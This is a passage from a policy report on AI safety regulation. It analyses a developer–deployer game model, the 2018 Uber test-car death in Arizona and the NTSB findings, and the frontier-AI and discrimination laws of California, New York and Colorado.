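The effect is so general because a floor just below the old safety level lowers the developer's revenue slightly and its costs much more. With a floor of 0.49 in the example, revenue falls by 0.005 and costs fall by 0.0625.

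The loss of safety may still be small. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games in which the companies could renegotiate their shares of the revenue once they knew the rule. Some floors still made the product less safe, but only within a narrow range and with modest effects. In a worked example from the preprint, a floor of 0.49 leads the companies to give the developer about 88% of the revenue, which keeps the developer investing. The product's safety ends at 0.49 instead of 0.50, though the deployer makes no profit.

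### Rules that both companies would welcome

The preprint also describes a case in which regulation works well. The regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 from the finished product, so each company has to add 0.5. Each then earns 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5² = 0.25, a third more than with no rule, and the product is twice as safe. The table uses the same formulas to compare this case with the earlier ones and with rules that bind only one of the companies.

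| Rule | Developer's model | Finished product | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer 0.5, deployer 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Deployer 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |

The companies need a law to make them do something profitable because each pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the revenue. Suppose they agreed privately to add 0.5 each. Once the developer had added its 0.5, the deployer could add only 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never made the agreement. It can foresee this, so it invests only 0.25.

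A floor on both companies solves the problem because neither can go back on its part. Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device. They proved that in a broad class of games, both companies gain if the regulator sets the developer's floor slightly above what it would have done anyway and raises the floor for the finished product by twice as much. The condition is like the one for backfiring, except that it also excludes games where safety and performance reinforce each other very strongly. In those games, the market may already lead the companies to invest enough for their own purposes.

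The rival developers discussed earlier also needed a rule before they could trust each other, but here the companies are a supplier and its customer. The preprint suggests that this may explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. That is plausible, but so is Joshua Levine's suspicion that they want to keep out competitors.

### Regulating uses but not development

Some opponents of AI regulation want rules for how people use AI and few or none for how developers build it. Perault (2025) argues for this approach in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. He points out that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Legislators likewise left the basic protocols of the internet alone and regulated the websites and browsers that people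 used. He argues that rules on development would burden small companies most and would not change whether a criminal who used AI was liable. He would rather help prosecutors enforce existing laws.

*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, by a16z, calls regulating development a "bank shot", an indirect way to prevent harm. It says that prosecuting fraudsters is a more direct way to stop fraud than asking everyone who builds a tool to assess whether a fraudster might use it.

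In the model, the nearest equivalent to looser rules for developers is a floor for the deployer and none for the developer. Suppose a law requires 0.30 from the developer and 0.45 from the finished product. The developer invests 0.30, the deployer adds its usual 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.55. If the government then abolishes the developer's duty in the name of innovation, the developer invests nothing and safety falls to 0.45. If it abolishes both duties instead, safety settles at 0.50. Repealing only the developer's duty can therefore reduce safety more than repealing both. The developer also earns the most under this partial repeal, at 0.225, compared with 0.1875 under complete repeal and 0.185 under the original law.

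This argument gives no reason to prefer complete repeal to a better rule. With the 0.40 floor, requiring just 0.12 from the developer would stop the backfire, because the developer could no longer save enough by holding back. The developer would voluntarily return to 0.25, and the product would return to 0.50. A government that wanted to keep the burden on developers light could therefore avoid this problem by requiring less of them than they would have done voluntarily.

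A strict rule on uses can also work. With a floor of 1.0 on the deployer alone, the product still reaches 1.0, and the developer invests about 0.29 because the deployer would otherwise refuse the deal. But the deployer makes no profit, while the developer earns 0.41. This complicates Perault's claim that leaving development unregulated protects small companies. Start-ups that train their own models would benefit, but those that build products on someone else's model could have to pay for safety work the larger company had stopped doing.

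The game is an imperfect match for Perault's proposal because he mainly wants to enforce general laws after harm occurs, whereas in the game a product must meet a fixed safety standard before sale. The comparison works best when the deployer is in a field with product standards, such as medicine, and worst when the user is a criminal, who has no interest in adding safeguards that the developer left out. A rule on uses could still deter some criminals, but it would give the developer little reason to make the model harder to misuse.

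The White House has proposed a version of the idea for American states. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), states could enforce general laws against developers and users, but could not regulate AI development or penalize developers when other people used their AI models unlawfully. In the theoretical model, it doesn't matter whether a state or the federal government sets the minimum standard for developers, so the danger arises only if Congress does not replace the state rules.

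Later proposals would fill at least part of that gap. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would block state laws on model development for three years but make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Even a16z has come to support one federal duty on developers, a national standard for model transparency, which it includes in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. That standard would not set a safety floor, but it could help deployers see how much safety work a developer had left for them.

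### Comparisons with older laws

The model contains no data, and Laufer and colleagues say their results show what can happen, not what existing AI laws have done. They offer some comparisons from other industries. In the 1990s an American court held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's post because it moderated its content, while another had cleared CompuServe, which did not moderate. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects such companies from liability, partly because it worried that the rulings would discourage moderation. This is a good example of a legal duty that discouraged care, but the rulings penalized the careful company directly, whereas in the model a company does less because it can rely on someone else to do more.

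Amazon's delivery contractors are a closer match to the model. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving these firms and the strict financial and managerial policies that Amazon imposed on them. Amazon denies liability and says the contractors are responsible. As in the model, a powerful company affects how safely a smaller one works, while the legal duty falls on the smaller one. Still, nobody has shown that the duty on the contractors backfired, meaning that deliveries would have been safer without it.

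### What the result depends on

The assumption that buyers pay for safety strongly favours the backfiring result. Because they pay for it, the unregulated product reaches a safety level of 0.50, which a weak rule can then lower. If buyers paid nothing for safety, companies would provide none without a rule, so no floor could reduce it. If they paid a fifth as much as in the example, the unregulated product would reach only 0.10, and only floors between 0.075 and 0.10 would backfire. The effect is plausible for clinics, which will pay for accurate summaries. But buyers have little reason to pay for strangers' safety, so almost any serious rule against harm to outsiders would be too strong to backfire.

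The assumption that companies always obey the rules also favours the backfire result. The developer cuts its investment only because it can count on the deployer to make up the difference. If the deployer might ignore the 0.40 floor and add its usual 0.25, the developer gains from cutting back only if it is more than 80% sure that the deployer will comply. Weak enforcement therefore makes a backfire less likely, but it also makes the damage greater when one happens. A developer that is 90% sure invests 0.025, and if the deployer then cheats, the product's safety level is 0.275. The commitment result also depends on enforcement, because a deployer that expects no penalty will go back to adding 0.25.

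In the model, a deployer can supply anything the developer leaves out, if it pays for it. But Laufer himself says that a medical software company could not easily find weaknesses inherited from the original AI model. If a regulator could detect those weaknesses, the developer would have to fix them itself or lose its customer. If the regulator could not detect them, the product might pass inspection and be less safe than the model predicts. The model also leaves out deployers who remove safeguards, the danger Williams and colleagues warned about.

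The game has only one developer, so the deployer cannot switch to another. Laufer and colleagues expect that competition between developers could weaken the backfiring effect, because deployers would prefer models with enough safety built in. Contracts might also help. The companies in the game can only agree on how to divide revenue, but a real deployer could require the developer to run certain tests, if it had a way to check the results.

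Neither payoff includes harm to third parties. Companies would ignore this harm anyway unless the law made them pay for it, so leaving it out does not make a backfire more likely. But the omission understates the seriousness of a backfire, because the drop from 0.50 to 0.40 would also hurt people outside the transaction.

The omission matters more for the result that good regulation can benefit everyone. Both companies earn the most when the product's safety is 1.0 and they share the work equally. But if every unit of safety also spared outsiders a loss of 1, the best level for society would be 2.0, at which neither company would make any profit. With the work still shared equally, both would prefer no rule to any required minimum above 1.5. Companies may therefore sincerely support some regulation but resist rules that are still well short of the best level for society.

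## Uber's test cars in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to the ride-hailing company Uber, and an Uber employee was in the driver's seat. Laufer and colleagues' model leaves out people like Herzberg, who had bought nothing from Uber and had no say in how safe its cars were. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, examined the company's precautions and Arizona's oversight in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

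### A choice between two states

In August 2015, Governor Doug Ducey ordered Arizona's state agencies to support companies testing self-driving cars. The order required a licensed driver authorized by the company to monitor each car, and allowed the state's transportation department to add rules, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. Ducey also set up an oversight committee, saying in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee* that policy had to adapt "to ensure we remain competitive in today's economy". The committee first met a year after the order, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Self-Driving Vehicles Oversight Committee to hold its first meeting* (2016). Voice Media Group's *New Rules* reports that it met once or perhaps twice and did little else.

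California had regulated tests of self-driving cars since 2014 and required a permit. Uber started a trial in San Francisco in December 2016 without one, and within about a week the state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The department said it should never have issued them, because the paperwork did not mark the cars as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). The next day Uber put the cars on trucks bound for Arizona (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Arizona officials were pleased, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) called the state ideal partly because "there are no special permits or licensing required".

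California told reporters that it could issue the permit less than 72 hours after receiving a complete application, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). The permit's conditions were more of a burden. According to the NTSB (2019), a company had to train its operators, test its cars in controlled conditions first, keep an operator driving or actively monitoring, carry no paying passengers and report crashes. It also had to report each year how often the self-driving system had disengaged, meaning that the system gave up control or the operator took it. Arizona required only that someone, in the car or elsewhere, direct the car if necessary.

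Uber evidently found California's conditions acceptable, because it was testing in San Francisco again by March 2018. But about half of its 200 self-driving cars were in Arizona, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*.

### The precautions Uber dropped or lacked

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that simplified the recording. Uber told the NTSB that this let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or remind her to pay attention.

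The cars were Volvos with a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both features whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Federal standards did not require either feature, so Uber broke no federal rule by disabling them.

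Uber's replacement was less capable in some respects. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited one second before acting, without alerting the operator. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. If the system still could not avoid the collision after the delay, it sounded an alert and gradually slowed the car. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

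The operator was therefore the main protection in an emergency, but Uber rarely checked that its operators were watching the road. A camera recorded the driver's seat, but supervisors usually looked at the recordings only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. Operators faced a severe penalty but had little chance of being caught, much like a company that expects few inspections.

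Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety.

### The last six seconds

The car's software did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It also discarded its record of an object's movements each time it reclassified the object. It reclassified Herzberg repeatedly, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. The table gives the sequence from the car's data.

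| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.8 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
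| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle again, now fully in the car's path; the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with one second left. She braked only after the car had hit Herzberg. Records showed that an account of hers was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a different phone, according to Newsday (2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond in time.

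Volvo's disabled braking system might well have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements with the system active, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, tested the same model of car on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

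The one-second delay probably mattered less than the limits Uber had placed on braking. Based on the speeds in the table, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began. Full braking would have stopped it in about 68 feet, not counting the time brakes take to reach full force. But the system could increase its braking only gradually, so even without the delay, the car would probably have hit her at more than 30 mph. Uber later removed the delay and let the system increase braking four times as fast.

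### The Board's findings

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight" of testing.

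Uber gave Arizona no application or safety statement before or during its tests, because the state did not ask for one. Ducey issued a new order on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, but it required a written declaration only for cars with nobody inside. Arizona therefore had no routine way to learn that Uber had halved the number of people in each car. The Board criticized the state for having no application process that dealt with safety, and for still not having one 20 months after Herzberg's death.

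### What made Uber more careful

Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after the crash. A week later Ducey suspended its tests in Arizona, calling the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first, as Fortune (2018) reported. Uber had already paused its tests, but the suspension meant it could no longer choose when to resume them in Arizona. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May.

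When Uber resumed testing that December, its cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system alerted both the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority. Uber also created a safety department under an experienced manager, independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars.

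The law required few of these changes. Pennsylvania had published guidance for testers in July 2018, but the state's testing permit was voluntary. Uber obtained one, and exceeded the guidance by using two people at 25 mph. The improvements followed a death, heavy publicity, two safety reviews, a federal investigation and the loss of Uber's main test site, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They also applied only to Uber, and when the NTSB finished its report, other developers could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

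The legal consequences for Uber were light, as far as outsiders can tell. It settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days. Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, could not learn the terms, so the payment cannot be compared with what Uber had saved by using fewer operators. A year after the crash, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but her letter (Polk, 2019) did not give her reasons.

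Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Vasquez, who had watched her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reported that her lawyer told the court a crash was "not a question of if but when" once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Uber, which had decided she should work alone, received no criminal penalty.

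### What a stricter rule would have secured

Moving the same tests to California would not have guaranteed the missing precautions. None of the permit conditions the NTSB listed required a second operator, Volvo's emergency braking, an immediate response to hazards or regular checks of the camera recordings. California required training for operators, but Uber already gave them at least three weeks of it. The duty to report disengagements may discourage care. The NTSB cites the researchers Koopman and Osyk's criticism that a company can improve its figures by making its system slower to give up control, while a more cautious company reports more disengagements.

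The rule that the Board recommended to Arizona would have come closer. It would have required a developer to explain how it would deal with inattentive operators and prevent crashes or make them less severe, and experts would have reviewed the plan before the state issued a permit. Uber could hardly have applied without a safety plan, and the reviewers would probably have asked what had replaced Volvo's emergency braking. Pennsylvania's reviewers asked all six applicants for more information before granting a permit, which suggests that this kind of review can be more than a formality.

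But a permit issued when Uber arrived in Arizona would have described cars with two people in them. Uber removed the second person about nine months later, so the rule would also have needed to make companies report such changes and wait for approval. A requirement about the braking delay would have been hard to write in advance, because few people outside Uber could have known about the delay.

Arizona law and Uber's own policy already prohibited Vasquez from watching her phone, so another rule would not have stopped her. The existing rules lacked enforcement, which Uber could have provided with the cameras it had already installed. Uber was also able to fix the radar conflict, and did so within nine months of the crash. A regulator could have made Uber fix it earlier, but only if the regulator had known about the problem.

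One crash cannot show how much Arizona's light oversight affected Uber's decisions. Pennsylvania had no guidance for testers at the time either, and the Board found no comprehensive studies of whether state rules made testing safer. Arizona had also declined to adopt a rule, not repealed one, and Uber moved there from a state that had adopted one. The case does show that a developer could remove several protections one after another without having to justify any of the removals to a regulator.

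### The rules for driverless cars in 2026

Arizona has kept its approach. The legislature wrote much of the 2018 order into law in 2021, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Under that order, a company that runs cars with nobody inside must declare in writing that the cars meet federal safety standards or have an exemption, can reach a safe state if the system fails, and satisfy the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The state can suspend or revoke a company's permission if it breaks the law, according to the Department of Energy. But in 2019 the NTSB found that Arizona had no process for checking whether the declarations were true.

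California still requires separate permits for testing with an operator, testing without one, and offering cars for public use. Since July 2026, its police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, has no performance standard for self-driving systems. According to the Office of Management and Budget, a planned rule would begin by asking the public how to assess these systems, and the agency expects to develop tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the agency was also working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road. That month its head told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern"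 of their cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026)).

In June 2025 the same agency also relaxed its 2021 order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. The agency still learns of deaths and serious injuries, but it has less information about the small collisions that might reveal a fault before it kills someone.

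The agency has also moved to give carmakers two more years to meet a requirement for automatic emergency braking, the kind of protection Uber had disabled (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). In June 2026 the government proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A car that never has a human driver has little need for a brake pedal, so this change probably reduces safety much less than delaying automatic braking does.

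The safety record varies by company. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that across 56.7 million miles its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Waymo supplied both the data and the analysis, but the result supports Arizona's view that welcoming the technology could eventually save lives. It does not show which state's rules work better, because it combines miles from Arizona, California and Texas.

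Avride, a smaller company, has done less well. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of its cars in Dallas and Austin, Texas, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Some of the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to stop for them, and every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride said its cars were having fewer incidents per mile. In August it recalled 223 vehicles to fix their software.

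## Duties of reasonable care in California and Colorado

Arizona let Uber decide how careful its tests should be, whereas legislators in California and Colorado tried to give AI developers a general duty of reasonable care, a legal duty to take the precautions a sensible person in the same position would take. California's bill covered catastrophes and Colorado's law covered discrimination, but neither duty took effect. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and Colorado's legislature replaced its law in 2026. Both states ended up with laws that mostly require companies to disclose information.

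### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, as well as some expensive modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

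A developer's duties would have begun before training. The developer would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut down promptly every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, it would have had to test the model and keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests, and it could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked its compliance every year. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people controlled, so it would have had little effect once a developer had published a model's weights.

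In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of companies that built similarly powerful models. The bill made none of these considerations conclusive. The comparison with other companies would have made it legally risky to lag behind competitors, but it could also have excused developers if the whole industry became careless.

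Even before anyone was harmed, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order a company to stop breaking the law, and could have sought a penalty for a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

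Penalties of that size could have changed the decision in the earlier example, where a $2 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. If the developer left the safeguard out and the state always proved a violation after an accident, the expected penalty would be 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million a year. That alone would make the safeguard worth buying, without counting damages. But if the state failed to prove its case more than one time in five, the expected penalty would be less than the safeguard's price. Such failures were likely, because experts disagree about which safeguards a frontier model needs.

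### The veto and the expert report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". But he thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also worried that the bill might curtail innovation, and objected that it did not take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

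Newsom was right that the cost of training is an imperfect guide to danger, but that is a reason to cover more models rather than to free the largest from any duty. His point about high-risk settings fits a medical device better than a general-purpose model, which can draft emails for one customer and help another plan a cyberattack. His demand for evidence was harder to answer in 2024, when few people outside the companies knew what precautions developers were taking or how well they worked.

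He asked a group of experts to advise on what should come next. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the work, and the group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The report did not support or oppose any bill. The experts summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outside experts evaluate models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the government collect reports of incidents. Among the report's historical examples was the tobacco industry, which knew far more than the public about the harm its products did.

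### SB 53, duty by duty

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office promised that the law would "boost innovation and protect public safety". Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Anthropic supported it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it.

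SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Newsom had criticized the earlier bill, SB 1047, for focusing only on the largest models, yet SB 53 covers models of the same size. A start-up with little revenue that raised $1 billion and spent it all on training one model would have had to follow SB 1047 in full, but would be exempt from most of the duties in SB 53.

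A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects unreleased weights. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. After a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

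When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

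Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They also may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

A large developer that breaks the rules on publishing, reporting or honesty, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, although the ban on false statements does.

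| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | Publish and follow a framework of the company's own design |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | Describe its approach to outside assessment |
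| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Published summary of results |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours if critical harm has become more likely | Report within 15 days, mostly after death, injury or catastrophe |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

The experts' report influenced the bill, but the law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch", while SB 53 requires neither. The legislature wrote in the law's preamble that safety would still depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the operative text does not require them to do so.

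### New York's amendment

New York went through the same change in a few months. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the act would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* adds that the technology industry had pressed for changes.

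The amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It also replaced the training-cost test with a test of $500 million in revenue, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules, which could make the law stricter later. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

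Hochul had a point, because "unreasonable risk" is vague and a company could break the law without knowing it. But the amended Act is more specific only about what a company must write down, not about how safe a model has to be. Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

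Colorado's law covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) made developers take reasonable care to guard consumers against algorithmic discrimination, whether they already knew of the risk or could reasonably have foreseen it. The Act defined such discrimination as unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. The duty applied to the system's intended and contracted uses. Deployers, the companies that used the systems to make decisions, owed a similar duty.

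The Act gave companies some guidance on what would count as reasonable care. If the Attorney General sued a developer that had met the Act's specific requirements, the court had to presume that the developer had used reasonable care unless the Attorney General proved otherwise. To earn the presumption, a developer had to tell deployers how it had tested the system for discrimination and what limitations the system had. It also had to publish a summary of how it managed the risk, and warn the Attorney General within 90 days of learning that the system had probably discriminated. Meeting these requirements would normally be enough, but a developer that had ignored an obvious problem could still be found careless.

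Deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Developers had duties too, so neither could easily leave the work to the other. Laufer and colleagues' model supports this arrangement, but the comparison is loose because reasonable care is much harder to measure than the safety levels in the model.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that summer they postponed the effective date to 30 June 2026.

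In 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, challenged the Act in federal court as unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*). On 27 April the court blocked enforcement while the case continued. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls this a temporary restraining order. The state's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement for the Act, whose duty of reasonable care had never applied to any company. The court had issued only a provisional order by then, so the repeal left open whether a state may impose such a duty.

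### What Colorado requires now

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repealed the duty of reasonable care. The bill will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's challenge could delay it. It requires developers to tell deployers a system's purpose, the kinds of data they trained it on, its known limitations and how people should monitor it. Developers must also announce important updates and keep records for three years.

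Deployers must tell people when AI will influence a decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the AI's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bill drops the annual impact assessments and the risk management programme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that the bill removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (EPIC (2026)).

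Only the Attorney General can enforce these rules. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, the Attorney General must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company can therefore expect almost no fine for an accidental first violation, however likely the state is to notice it. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

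The legislature left more of the existing law on discrimination in place. A person who suffers discrimination can still sue under that law, and complying with the new Act is not a defense. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and a contract generally cannot make one pay for the other's share. A large developer therefore cannot use its bargaining power to shift all of the legal risk to its customers, which gives it some reason to keep testing.

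### What developers may now leave out

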